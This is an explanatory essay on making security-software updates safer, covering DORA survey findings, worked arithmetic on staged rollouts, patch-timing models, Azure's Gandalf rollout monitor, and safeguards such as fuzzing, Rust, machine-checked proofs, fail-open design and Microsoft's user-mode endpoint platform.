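Waiting longer does not reliably expose a fault either. Schell describes a Microsoft 365 outage on 12 and 13 November 2026 that affected about 80% of the service's customers. Microsoft traced it to a bug in a July update, which did no visible harm for four months, until the system's load exceeded the level used in tests. More time helps only if somebody uses it to create the conditions that trigger the fault.

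### What DORA's surveys found

DORA is a Google research programme that has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. It asks how often a team releases changes, how long a change takes to go live, what share of changes cause a failure that needs repair, and how quickly the team recovers. Its best-known finding is that speed and stability tend to go together. Teams that release many times a day generally have fewer failed changes than teams that release every few months.

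The pattern is not perfectly regular. In DORA's 2024 report, the fastest group of teams had to repair about 5% of its changes and the slowest about 40%. But the second-fastest group had to repair about 20%, twice the rate of the third-fastest group.

DORA's 2019 report also found that teams needing approval from an outside body or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be among the lowest performers. The researchers found no evidence that a more formal approval process was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. This fits the incidents above. A committee would probably not have noticed the mismatch in CrowdStrike's software, whereas a test machine would have crashed. However, risky organisations may be the ones that set up strict boards, in which case the boards could be helping even though teams that have them perform worse.

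Of DORA's findings, those on AI come closest to the claim about time pressure. Its 2024 survey linked greater use of AI to slightly slower delivery and to lower stability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reported that by the summer of 2025, 95% of respondents relied on AI and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive, though about 30% had little or no trust in the code it produced. AI use was now linked to faster delivery, but still to lower stability. Google Cloud (2025) attributed the lower stability to the growing volume of changes, which destabilises teams that lack strong automated testing, good version control and fast feedback.

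DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the gains were "not a huge improvement". The survey measures effects in standard deviations, so the results cannot be converted into a number of extra outages. In the 2026 conference talk *AI is an Amplifier*, Harvey discussed code review as a bottleneck that engineering leaders have to get past. The DevOps Paradox podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) similarly summarises DORA's May 2026 report on the returns from AI as saying that organisations without mature platforms, clear workflows and strong reviews amplify their problems when they adopt AI.

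DORA's main finding does not rule out time pressure as the cause of failures, although people who favour fast release often cite it to argue that it does. The finding is inconclusive partly because DORA's fast teams typically send small changes through automated tests and can reverse them easily. CrowdStrike's content updates and Cloudflare's configuration changes were frequent because they skipped some of those steps. The survey shows that a company can be quick while keeping its checks, but it offers little evidence about what happens when a company becomes quick by dropping them.

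The direction of cause is also uncertain. A team with good tests and loosely connected systems will be both fast and stable, without either causing the other. A team whose systems rarely fail may be free to release more often. Respondents also report their own speed and failures, and those who think well of their team may give favourable answers on both.

DORA's failure rate also counts every failure equally, however much damage it does. CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 content updates a day, or about 4,000 a year. Even if 100 others had needed repair in 2024, besides the one that crashed 8.5 million computers, its failure rate would have been about 2.5%, half that of DORA's fastest group. A company can have a low failure rate and still release one of the most damaging updates in history, because the damage depends mostly on how many machines receive a bad change before anyone notices.

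Vendors could provide better evidence by publishing how many urgent and routine updates they send, which checks each kind goes through, and how many of each they have to withdraw. Outsiders could then compare the withdrawal rates directly. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare have published detailed accounts of their worst failures, but neither has released these counts.

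## How much protection is lost by releasing an update in stages?

A staged rollout limits the damage from a faulty update by making most machines wait. Most updates are sound, so waiting usually just leaves those machines without the new protection for longer. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on a few quantities, and vendors publish only some of them.

### The trade-off as arithmetic

Staging pays when

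p × N × (1 − f) > h × k × T

The left side is the average number of machines per update that staging saves from a crash. p is the chance that the update is faulty, N is the number of machines due to receive it, and f is the share that already have it when the vendor notices the fault and stops the release.

The right side is the damage attackers do during the rollout. Here h is the number of machines per hour they would take over if none had the update, and k is the harm from a compromised machine relative to a crashed one. T is the share of machines still without the update, added up over the rollout in hours. If half the machines wait for an hour, T is 0.5, the same as leaving all of them unprotected for half an hour.

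In this illustrative example, a vendor sends each update to 0.1% of its ten million machines immediately, 1% after 15 minutes, 10% after 30 minutes and all of them after an hour. One update in 10,000 crashes every machine that loads it, and the vendor notices within ten minutes. Without staging, a faulty update would crash all ten million machines, an average of 1,000 crashes per update released. With staging, it would crash only the first 10,000, an average of one per update, so staging prevents about 999 crashes per update.

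| Minutes after release | Share with the update | Share waiting | Hours of full exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.2498 |
| 15 to 30 | 1% | 99% | 0.2475 |
| 30 to 60 | 10% | 90% | 0.4500 |
| Total | | | 0.9473 |

Staging therefore adds the equivalent of about 0.95 hours of full exposure, and it is worthwhile as long as h × k is below about 1,055 an hour (999 ÷ 0.9473). If a compromised machine is ten times as bad as a crashed one, the limit is about 105 compromised machines an hour, or 2,500 a day. This counts only machines that the update would have protected and that nothing else on them would have. A routine rule probably prevents far fewer compromises, though vendors don't publish the figure.

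Better general protection also lowers h. A machine that can stop an unfamiliar attack without a new rule loses little by waiting an hour for one. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reports that Tomer Weingarten, head of CrowdStrike's competitor SentinelOne, argued after the July 2024 crash that security products should rely less on constant updates and more on a resilient system on the device.

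Most of the waiting in this example has no benefit. If the vendor always notices a fault within ten minutes, it could send the update to everyone after ten minutes. T would fall to 0.17 hours and the limit would rise to 6,000 an hour. The later rings are useful only for faults that the first one misses.

The averages also treat ten million crashes on one morning as no worse than 1,000 crashes with each of 10,000 updates. In practice, ten million crashes at once are much worse, because backups fail too and there aren't enough technicians, so the case for staging is stronger than the formula suggests.

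### A worm and a targeted attack

A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself, so h grows while the vendor waits. Suppose a worm controls 1,000 of the ten million machines and doubles every ten minutes when nobody has the update. The rollout slows it slightly by removing targets. The 0.95 hours of full exposure are equivalent to 57 minutes of unhindered spread, or about 5.7 doublings, after which the worm controls about 51,400 machines. Staging has saved 999 machines but let the worm take 50,400 more, so the vendor should not use this schedule.

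Releasing the update to 0.1% of machines and waiting ten minutes before releasing it to the rest does much better. The number of compromised machines doubles about once during the wait, so roughly 1,000 more machines are compromised and roughly 1,000 fewer crash. If a compromised machine is worse than a crashed one, releasing to everyone at once is still slightly better.

But this assumes that a rule written during an outbreak is as reliable as a routine one. If the hurried rule has a 1% chance of crashing machines, staging saves 99,900 machines on average. The ten-minute hold is then clearly worthwhile, and even the hour-long schedule is worthwhile as long as k is below about 2. An emergency is a reason to shorten the first wait, but not to remove it unless the rule is very reliable.

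Some worms spread too fast for staging to matter. Slammer, in January 2003, doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first and infected most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Protection against such a worm has to be in place before it starts spreading.

A slow, targeted attack gives a very different result. Suppose a group of spies breaks into 12 of the vendor's ten million machines each day, so that h is 0.5. The group averages about half a break-in during the hour-long rollout. Staging is worthwhile unless each break-in does as much harm as about 2,100 crashes. That is possible if the victim is a defence ministry, or a software company whose own products would carry the attack to others. In that case the vendor can reduce the harm by putting likely targets in an early ring.

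A vendor can learn something about h from the first ring by counting how often the new rule detects an attack there. Five detections in 15 minutes on 10,000 machines would suggest about 20,000 an hour across the whole fleet, which is a strong reason to speed up the release. Zero detections would be less informative, because by the same rule of thumb that applied to CrowdStrike's accident-free decade, they would still be compatible with up to 12,000 an hour. Some of the detected attacks would have failed without the rule, so the count overstates the danger.

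### An estimate of p from published counts

CrowdStrike releases 10 to 12 content updates a day, and Meyers told Congress that it had gone a decade without a similar incident. At 11 a day, ten years comes to about 40,000 updates. One disaster in that time gives a rough estimate for p of 1 in 40,000, a quarter of the value in the example. At that p, staging saves about 250 machines per update and is worthwhile as long as h × k is below about 264 an hour.

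One event gives only a rough estimate of the rate. At the 95% confidence level, it is compatible with a true average of between about 0.03 and 5.6 disasters per 40,000 updates, which puts the limit between 7 and about 1,500 an hour. CrowdStrike probably also sent fewer updates in its early years, in which case p was higher.

The estimate covers only the fault that crashed computers. Staging can also catch a rule that quarantines harmless files, as Webroot's did in 2017, or one that slows machines down. Such faults are probably more common than mass crashes but usually do less damage to each machine, so a fuller calculation would need a separate p and k for each kind.

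### Models of when to patch

Customers faced this trade-off long before security vendors began to stage their rules. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, set it out for an administrator deciding when to install a patch. As a patch ages without complaints, the chance that it is faulty falls. Meanwhile the chance of a break-in rises as attackers share tools for exploiting the flaw. The administrator should patch at the first moment when

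(chance the patch fails × cost of recovering from it) + cost of patching ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of recovering from that

If the cost of installing the patch is close to zero, this reduces to p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t), where C is the cost of recovering from a break-in divided by the cost of recovering from a bad patch. C has the same role as k. Beattie and colleagues thought C was often close to 1, because both kinds of recovery may amount to reinstalling the system, but usually somewhat higher, because a break-in also has to be investigated. It could be below 1 if a bad patch corrupted files unnoticed for a year.

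Beattie and colleagues looked at 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Vendors had issued patches for 112 and later revised or withdrew 20 of those, or 18%. Vendors took a median of 17.5 days to announce a problem with a patch. At that point, about 10 of the 102 patches that still seemed good were faulty. The number of newly discovered faults levelled off at about 10 and 30 days, so they suggested patching at one of those times. They could not find reliable data on the chance of a break-in, and left administrators to estimate it.

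In a footnote, they admitted that the delay would become much less effective if everyone followed their advice, because administrators who wait rely on others to install the patch and report problems. A vendor's staged rollout solves this by selecting who installs the patch first. On the wider internet, administrators still relied on one another informally. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023), a case study of system administrators' online communities, describes how members quickly noticed that Microsoft had re-released a withdrawn hotfix on 30 August 2017, alerted one another, and worked out which earlier updates they had to uninstall first.

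Later, in *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) collected records of 350 real campaigns run from 2008 to 2020 by 86 advanced persistent threats, the skilled and often state-backed groups that pursue chosen targets. They replayed the campaigns against hypothetical organisations that updated five common Windows programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Acrobat Reader, at different speeds. Compared with updating immediately, waiting a month multiplied an organisation's odds of being compromised by 4.9, and waiting three months multiplied them by 9.1. Even an organisation that updated immediately would have been compromised by between 14% and 33% of the attacks aimed at it.

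These delays are hundreds of times longer than a staged rollout of detection rules. If the extra risk built up evenly over the month, an hour's delay would raise the odds by about 0.5%. But the risk may build up unevenly, since attackers can study a patch as soon as it appears, and today's attackers are faster than those in the data. An hour of staging by the vendor makes almost no difference for patches that customers install weeks later anyway.

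Di Tizio and colleagues also found that an organisation that has to test before updating could install only the versions that fix publicly known flaws, about 12% of all updates, without significantly changing its odds of being compromised. *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023) builds on this work and recommends either updating at once or waiting for a published flaw, because installing every update after a testing delay carries the same risk as installing only those fixes and takes more work. That advice suits ordinary software better than detection rules, which are useful only against attacks, so a vendor has few unnecessary ones to skip.

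### How quickly a bad release shows itself

The ten minutes in the worked example are an assumption. The best published evidence on detection speed is *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which describes a system that monitors rollouts on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and stops the bad ones. Azure was releasing more than 300 changes a day, and about 45% of its groups of servers received several changes on the same day. When servers began to fail, engineers had trouble telling which change was responsible, or whether the cause was a faulty network card instead.

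Gandalf first compares each kind of fault with a forecast based on the previous 30 days and flags any that exceeds the forecast by more than four standard deviations. Each fault then counts against every change that reached the same server shortly before it, and in favour of those that arrived afterwards, since they can't have caused it. Gandalf gives recent changes more weight. If the most suspect change affects enough servers or customers, Gandalf stops it.

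A quick analysis covers only the hour before and after each change and reaches a decision in about five minutes. A slower one covers 30 days of data and takes about three hours. Li and colleagues wrote that most catastrophic faults appear within an hour, but one of their examples took more than 32 hours to appear. They also warned that faster data processing would not eliminate the wait, because the system needs time to collect enough evidence.

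Over eight months in 2018, Microsoft's Gandalf system caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs alongside customers' virtual machines. It blocked 99.2% of suspicious rollouts before they left the test, canary and pilot stages. No bad rollout caused a serious outage of Azure's computing service in that period. These results come from Microsoft's assessment of its own system.

False alarms increase T by delaying good updates. Among more than 1,200 regional releases of Azure's management services, Gandalf raised two false alarms and missed two real faults. If each false alarm had delayed an update by three hours, the average delay across all releases would have been about 18 seconds. Overall, Gandalf cut total deployment time by more than half, mainly because managers no longer had to clear suspicious alerts by email. In one case, managers asked to bypass its decision because they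 thought the failures were unrelated to their change. Gandalf flagged the update again in the pilot regions, and the team found that the change had caused the failures.

Azure's servers are always on and reporting to Microsoft. An endpoint vendor has to judge a release from laptops that may be asleep or offline, so ten minutes may be too little time to detect a problem subtler than a mass crash.

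### The schedules vendors publish

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both extended their use of staged release after their outages. Customers want to know how long each stage lasts, but the published schedules give little detail.

Microsoft gives the most detail. For Defender's monthly updates to its engine and other program code, it offers customers a series of channels and suggests which machines belong in each. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes the steps before any customer receives an update. According to CrowdStrike's developer documentation, customers can set its content to early access, general availability or pause, and can add a delay in hours. CrowdStrike's anniversary account adds that they can pin a machine to one content version.

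| Updates | Order of release | Published timing |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, monthly code | Microsoft's own devices; Beta (test machines only); Preview; then 10% to 100% of everyone else. Customers can hold machines back in Staged (about 10% suggested), Broad or Critical | Critical machines wait 48 hours; no other figure |
| Defender, daily detection updates | Microsoft's own devices; early-access customers; then everyone gradually | Several cycles a day; no hours for each stage |
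| CrowdStrike content | Internal tests; early access; general availability | Customers can add hours; the vendor's own intervals are unpublished |
| Azure infrastructure, 2020 | Stage; canary; pilot; a lightly used region; a busier one; half of each pair of regions; the other half | More than a fifth of rollouts took over 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) |

A customer who wanted to test Defender updates before their general release asked on Microsoft's forum how many hours or days separate the channels. Microsoft replied with a link to a description of the process but gave no figure. Outsiders therefore can't calculate T for either endpoint product. If CrowdStrike released its 10 to 12 daily updates one after another, each rollout would have to finish in about two hours, but rollouts can overlap, so each may take longer.

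The 48-hour delay applies to program code, which rarely contains an urgent defence. It causes about 50 times as much exposure on the delayed machines as the whole hour-long rollout in the example, so it would be a poor choice for detection rules. It would also be risky when an engine update fixes a flaw in Defender itself, such as ShieldBreak.

Two other changes affect the timetable. In May 2026 Microsoft began delivering updates to Defender's endpoint-detection component separately from the monthly Windows updates, and expected to finish the move by autumn, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026). It can now release detection improvements without waiting for the next Windows release. Since 2024 Microsoft has also required outside security vendors in its Microsoft Virus Initiative to release updates in rings.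 David Weston, who was in charge of Windows security, said about a year after the crash that dozens of vendors had complied and others were still working on it (CRN's *Microsoft OS Security Exec Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment Practices*).

### When the first ring misses the fault

A first ring catches only faults that can occur on its machines. Microsoft's first ring contains millions of devices, but one company manages all of them. The faults Gandalf caught most often were incompatibilities with hardware or software versions that the early stages lacked, and failures in components that relied on the changed one. Weston gave the same reason for requiring a good mix of locations and hardware in each ring.

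Missing the fault once is cheaper than it sounds. In the worked example:

| Vendor notices the fault after | Share already reached | Machines saved per update | Staging pays while h × k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.1% | 999 | 1,055 an hour |
| 20 minutes | 1% | 990 | 1,045 an hour |
| 40 minutes | 10% | 900 | 950 an hour |
| More than 60 minutes | 100% | 0 | Never |

Staging saves nearly as much if the second or third ring exposes the fault before the final release. The later rings therefore need to include the kinds of machine that the first lacks. Random selection helps with rare configurations. If one machine in 1,000 has a certain network card, a random ring of 10,000 will almost certainly include some. If only one in 10,000 has it, the ring has a 37% chance of including none, but a fault limited to those machines would crash only about 1,000 of the ten million.

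Customers' choices make the early rings less like a random sample. Microsoft advises customers to put less valuable machines in earlier rings and more valuable ones in later rings. This benefits each customer, but it fills the early rings with test laptops and leaves the busy database servers until the end. Microsoft also asks customers to keep some machines in the Preview and Staged channels, so that faults specific to their own systems show up early. If a customer doesn't choose a channel, Microsoft assigns one, which may be an early one. That gives Microsoft a more varied sample, but some customers end up testing updates on important machines without having decided to.

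Faults that appear late are harder to catch, because adding rings doesn't help if the rollout finishes before they appear. Suppose 10% of faults take 32 hours to show. Holding the update at the first ring for that long would save about 100 more machines per update but add about 31 hours of exposure, so it would be worthwhile only if h × k were below about 3 an hour. By this reasoning, vendors can reasonably hold driver code for weeks, since attackers gain little from the delay, but they can't do the same with detection rules. For rules, the remaining protections are quick rollback and a limit on the harm each rule can do.

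A longer rollout of the agent's code would not have exposed CrowdStrike's fault, because no rule triggered it until July. An update therefore needs its own staged rollout, even when several similar ones have already gone out safely.

### Crashed machines cannot report

A crashed computer sends no error message, so to the vendor it looks like a laptop that has gone to sleep. CrowdStrike said the number of connected agents normally varies by about 1% from week to week. If a ring of 10,000 machines varied that much between readings, an update could crash nearly 100 of them without the drop standing out. At the same rate, it would crash almost 100,000 machines in a fleet of ten million.

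Google's method of comparing a canary with machines still on the old version can find much smaller faults. Suppose a vendor compares the ring with a random group of the same size, and 1% of machines normally stop reporting in any ten minutes. About 100 machines in each group would then stop reporting, and the two counts would differ by about 14 through chance alone. An update that crashed another 0.5% of the ring would make them differ by about 50, which chance would rarely produce.

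The vendor can also set the release system to proceed only when enough machines in the ring have loaded the update and reported some minutes later that they are still running, rather than whenever no errors arrive. A total failure, such as the one in July 2024, then stops the release even if nobody has noticed it, because the failed machines send no reports.

Computers are also getting better at recovering from crashes. Weston, who led Microsoft's response to the CrowdStrike crash, told CRN about a Windows feature called Quick Machine Recovery. After repeated crashes, the computer restarts in a recovery environment and checks Windows Update for a repair. He said the feature could have deleted CrowdStrike's faulty file remotely. Easier recovery makes a crash less harmful relative to a break-in, which raises k and weakens the case for long rollouts.

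### Attackers who study the early release

The formula treats h as fixed, but a release can raise it. Attackers can work out a flaw from its patch, or test versions of their malware against a new rule until one evades it. In a staged release, an attacker with a subscription and a machine in the early-access ring can get the update while most machines are still waiting for it.

The harm depends on whether attackers can act before the rollout ends. In the worked example, an attacker who needs 30 minutes to turn the update into an attack has 0.45 hours of full exposure left to use, and one who needs more than an hour has none. AI tools are shortening the time attackers need, as the evidence on the speed of attacks showed, but an hour is still tight for obtaining an update, building an attack and launching it widely. A rollout that takes several days gives them plenty of time. Vendors should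 therefore finish a rollout quickly when the update reveals a flaw, and can take longer when it reveals nothing useful to attackers.

Keeping the first ring inside the vendor also helps, because attackers normally can't get a copy of the update from there. The 10,000 machines in the example would be a small part of Microsoft's internal fleet. The drawback, as described above, is that the vendor's own machines are less varied than its customers'.

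Another approach is to give machines waiting for the update a narrower, temporary protection. Microsoft has a preview feature in Defender called vulnerability shielding, which uses AI to choose such a protection for a vulnerable machine until its owner installs the patch. Microsoft justifies the feature by the number of flaws, 1,413 of which it counted in October 2026 alone, and by attackers' ability to exploit them within hours. But a shield is also an automated change to a live system, so sending a faulty one to every vulnerable machine at once could cause the kind of widespread failure that staging the patch is meant to prevent.

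### Protecting the most exposed machines first

The example assumes that all machines are equally likely to be attacked, but a server that anyone on the internet can reach is in far more danger than an office computer behind a firewall. Suppose 5% of the ten million machines attract 80% of the attacks, and the vendor updates all of those at the 15-minute mark, leaving the rest of the schedule unchanged. The hours of full exposure fall from 0.95 to 0.39, and the limit on h × k rises from 1,055 to about 2,530 an hour, even though the rollout takes just as long.

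If the first ring misses a fault, the second ring would crash about 500,000 machines instead of 100,000, and many of them would be the servers that customers depend on most. A public web server is often both valuable and exposed, so putting it in the second ring conflicts with Microsoft's advice to update valuable machines last.

Azure pairs its regions and releases a change to one region in each pair before the other, so a bad change shouldn't disable both. As a similar compromise, an organisation with two public servers doing the same job could put one in an early ring and the other in the last. If the update is bad, the second server keeps the service running. If it is good and an attack begins during the rollout, the organisation can direct all its traffic to the updated server, provided that server can carry the load.

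## Which checks add little or no delay?

Staging takes time because some machines get a new rule only after others have. Other safeguards run on the vendor's own computers before release, or are built permanently into the software and add no delay to each new rule. Vendors rarely publish how long their checks take, so outsiders have to estimate most of these times.

### Loading the real file on test machines

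A vendor can load the exact file that customers will receive into the same program they run, then use the machine normally for a few minutes. It can keep virtual machines (complete computers simulated in software) ready for this test. A one-minute test would probably have exposed the fault in CrowdStrike's July 2024 rule, and a five-minute test leaves time to open documents, browse the web and start a scan.

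Testing an update on many machines takes no longer than testing it on one, because the tests can run at the same time. If a vendor tests 11 updates a day on 100 configurations for five minutes each, it needs 5,500 minutes of machine time a day, or about four machines running around the clock. CrowdStrike had such a test in place 18 days after its outage.

The same test would have caught Cloudflare's overlong data file of November 2025 within seconds, because the new proxy stopped when it read the file. It would have caught the December 2025 fault only if run on the old proxy, and the 2019 rule only if it measured processor time. Most Defender scans in August 2026 would have failed on a test machine, but some stopped only near the end, so a five-minute test could have missed those.

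Some bad rules do harm without crashing anything. A vendor can find them by running each new rule over a large collection of legitimate files and comparing the machine's settings before and after. That probably adds a few minutes if many machines share the work. It would have stopped Webroot's 2017 rule and the Defender rule that removed DigiCert's root certificates. It would also have stopped McAfee's 2010 rule if the collection had included files from Windows XP Service Pack 3. The main weakness of all such tests is that the test machines may differ from customers' machines.

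### Fuzzing

Fuzz testing need not delay an update, because it can run continuously against the program long before anybody writes a particular rule. CrowdStrike had almost five months for such testing between releasing its new Template Type and sending the rule that crashed it.

A fuzzer that fills in the rule's fields at random is better than one that feeds the agent random bytes, which would probably have achieved little because a garbled file is likely to fail an early format check. If each field had an even chance of getting a specific pattern instead of a wildcard, about half of the generated rules would have had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The chance of ten rules in a row leaving that field as a wildcard is 1 in 1,024.

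Outsiders can fuzz a security product too. InfoGuard Labs, a security research team, tested a Sophos kernel driver with snapshot fuzzing, which saves the state of a running machine and restores it before each new input. But fuzzing detects crashes and hangs, not a rule that quarantines part of Windows, and it tries only a small share of the possible inputs.

### Rules that cannot run without limit

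A vendor can use a matching engine with a guaranteed limit on running time, such as one based on Thompson's method. On 1,000 characters with no equals sign, that method tracks at most four positions at once in the pattern that caused Cloudflare's 2019 outage, so it needs about 4,000 steps instead of about 168 million attempts. Rule writers lose a few features, such as requiring a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part.

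A limit on running time does not prevent other faults. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* says that its driver contains no interpreter capable of general-purpose computing, but the July rule crashed Windows.

On Linux, CrowdStrike uses a stricter system called BPF. Before Linux runs a BPF program in its kernel, a verifier examines the code and rejects the program unless it can show that the program will finish and stay within its permitted memory. This usually takes well under a second. The verifier is complicated kernel code, and researchers have found security flaws in it.

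Microsoft's new platform for security vendors also restricts rules. DbgMan (2026) took its kernel driver apart and found, in *WESP*, that vendors' rules are converted into binary decision diagrams, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions. No path in a diagram leads back to an earlier question, so the driver always reaches an answer. Some rules can produce enormous diagrams, but the conversion happens in user mode, where running out of memory would not crash Windows.

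### Memory-safe languages

Unlike C++, which CrowdStrike used for its interpreter, Rust rejects much of the code that could read the wrong memory and checks a list's length whenever a program looks up an item by position. Using Rust doesn't delay content updates, but developers have to rewrite working software, which can take years. According to DbgMan, Microsoft wrote its new kernel driver in Rust.

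Rust helped in one of Cloudflare's 2025 outages but not the other. In December, the new Rust proxy handled the missing record that broke the old proxy. In November, the Rust code stopped when it found the overlong file. The same kind of stop inside a kernel driver can crash Windows, so although Rust would have detected CrowdStrike's out-of-bounds read, the driver would also have needed code to keep running afterwards.

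### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every input, including rules that nobody has written yet, whereas tests cover only some. Once a vendor has proved that no file can crash its interpreter, a new rule needs no further check for crashes. The obstacle used to be the labour required. For example, the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much cheaper method, which the AI company developed with a firm called Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

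The project began with fuzz tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each test passes input to one entry point of a library and checks for a crash. Claude had to prove that the program would exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. The program Rocq then checked each step of the proof.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian-language news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

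The attempt also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude patched bugs before completing some of the proofs, so those proofs apply to the repaired code.

The proofs do not establish that the libraries are free of bugs. They cover 239 entry points in a model of a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, and Anthropic conceded that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Proving that a program exits normally also does not prove that it gives the right answer. In at least one case Claude proved more, showing that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard. Anthropic also published specifications for the targets it could not prove.

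A week later, the security company Zellic reported a proof for a complete program on x86, the processor family in most office computers and servers (Leip 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). The proof assumes the exact processor of the developers' test machine and does not rule out a crash during startup. Part of the difficulty comes from the standard Linux library, whose routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions on that processor, compared with 14 in the simpler RISC-V library that Anthropic used.

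An endpoint agent would be harder to verify than any of these targets, because it runs many threads at once, partly inside the Windows kernel. A vendor could start with the small component that reads content files. An attempt to prove that CrowdStrike's interpreter never read past the end of its list should have failed at the 21st field and led engineers to the fault.

But a proof needs a statement of how many inputs the interpreter receives. If an engineer had copied the number 21 from the definitions file, the proof could have succeeded and the computers would still have crashed. CrowdStrike's validator relied on the same wrong number. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, explain that a checked proof shows only that its model meets its specification, so as proofs become easier to produce, the hard work shifts to writing the model and specification. They work for Runtime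 Verification, a company that sells verification services.

The proof also depends on the software around the program. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of zlib and found a buffer overflow in the supporting code of Lean, the language used for the proof.

### Range checks and the last good file

A range check compares a number with a limit just before the program uses it. If an agent looks up 21 fields for each of 1,000 events a second, and each check takes a nanosecond, the checks use 21 microseconds of every second, or about 0.002% of one processor core. CrowdStrike added its missing check six days after the crash.

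This check helps only if the program can do something safe when a file fails the check, and the best choice is usually to keep using the last good file. In November 2025, Cloudflare's previous file was only a few minutes old, so its bot filter would have lost almost nothing by continuing to use it.

An endpoint agent can also limit the damage from crashes it fails to prevent by keeping the old file when an update arrives and marking the new one as on trial. If the computer then runs normally for a set time, such as ten minutes, the agent removes the mark. If the computer restarts with the mark still there, the agent loads the old file. In July 2024 this would have reduced repeated crashes to one per computer, and most customers would have needed no technician. Windows 11 version 24H2 also cut the downtime of an unexpected restart to about two seconds for most users, according to Microsoft.

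The code that reads the mark has to run before any code that might crash. An attacker who can crash the computer during the trial can make it return to the old rules, perhaps just when the new ones would have caught the attack. Repeated failed trials on one machine should therefore alert the security team.

### Should a tool fail open?

When there is no good file to fall back on, a tool has to let activity through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). People who favour failing open point out that most errors are accidents. A hospital that loses its computers for a day is certain to suffer harm, while losing one security tool for a day may cause none. Failing closed also lets any attacker who can trigger the error shut the service down. CrowdStrike's agent already fails open to some extent, turning off certain functions to avoid a crash on Windows kernel versions that the company has not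 fully tested.

The case against failing open is that attackers look for errors they can cause. InfoGuard Labs found a flaw that let a user without administrator rights permanently stop most Windows endpoint agents. The agents mishandled Windows objects that already existed under certain names, so an attacker could create one in advance. The computer kept running without the agent, so the intruder could work unobserved. A firewall that lets a request through whenever its code fails has the same problem, because an attacker can include whatever causes the failure in every malicious request.

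The best response to an error depends on who controls the input that caused it. A vendor's data file affects everyone at once, and an ordinary attacker can't change it, so if the file is bad, the tool should use the old one or fail open. A web request or a downloaded file comes from a stranger, so if it makes the filter fail, the tool should block that one item. Blocking it does little harm even if the sender was innocent.

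This rule works only if the tool can contain the error. In 2019, one computation-heavy match used up processor time that every other request needed, so Cloudflare would have needed a time limit on each match to block only that request. The rule also doesn't cover what to do when an entire agent stops. One stopped agent suggests an attack, and thousands stopping within a minute suggest a bad update, but a worm that disables agents could also stop thousands that quickly.

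### Log-only mode

Running a new detection in log-only mode, which Cloudflare calls simulate mode, delays only automatic blocking. Customers get the detection at once, and a security team can act on its alerts.

A false alarm does no direct harm in this mode, so the vendor can try the rule on its whole fleet, which a staged rollout cannot safely do. Suppose a rule wrongly matches something on one machine in 10,000 each day. An early ring of 10,000 machines would produce about one false match a day, which engineers could easily miss. Ten million machines would produce about 1,000 a day, or about ten in the first 15 minutes.

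The vendor still has to separate false matches from real attacks. The worst mistakes are easy to recognise, because malware does not normally appear on most of the world's computers within minutes. McAfee's rule against `svchost.exe` and Microsoft's rule against DigiCert's root certificates would both have matched huge numbers of machines almost immediately. A vendor could automatically keep a rule in log-only mode if it matches more than a set number of machines in its first 15 minutes. A real worm outbreak would also exceed this limit, so a person would have to be available to override it.

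Log-only mode does not protect against faults caused by running a rule, such as Cloudflare's in 2019, so vendors should load a rule on test machines before they log its matches across the fleet.

### Moving security tools out of the Windows kernel

Microsoft released its Windows endpoint security platform for general use on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*. Security products using the platform run in user mode. They can block activity and receive information about files, processes, the registry (the Windows settings database) and the Object Manager, which keeps track of the resources programs use. The release came 26 months after Microsoft's summit with vendors in September 2024.

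Eight vendors, including Microsoft, have announced products that use the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos planned theirs for the end of 2026, CrowdStrike and ESET for early 2027, and SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI for the first half of 2027. Microsoft expects a preview version of Defender in early 2027. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the transition as partial. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu said the platform would "augment" its kernel protection, which suggests its driver will stay. In 2025, Microsoft presented the platform as an optional alternative to kernel mode, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*.

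If CrowdStrike's interpreter had run in user mode in July 2024, the faulty memory read would have crashed one process and left Windows running. About 8.5 million computers might have lost CrowdStrike's protection until they downloaded a new file, which they could have done without a technician.

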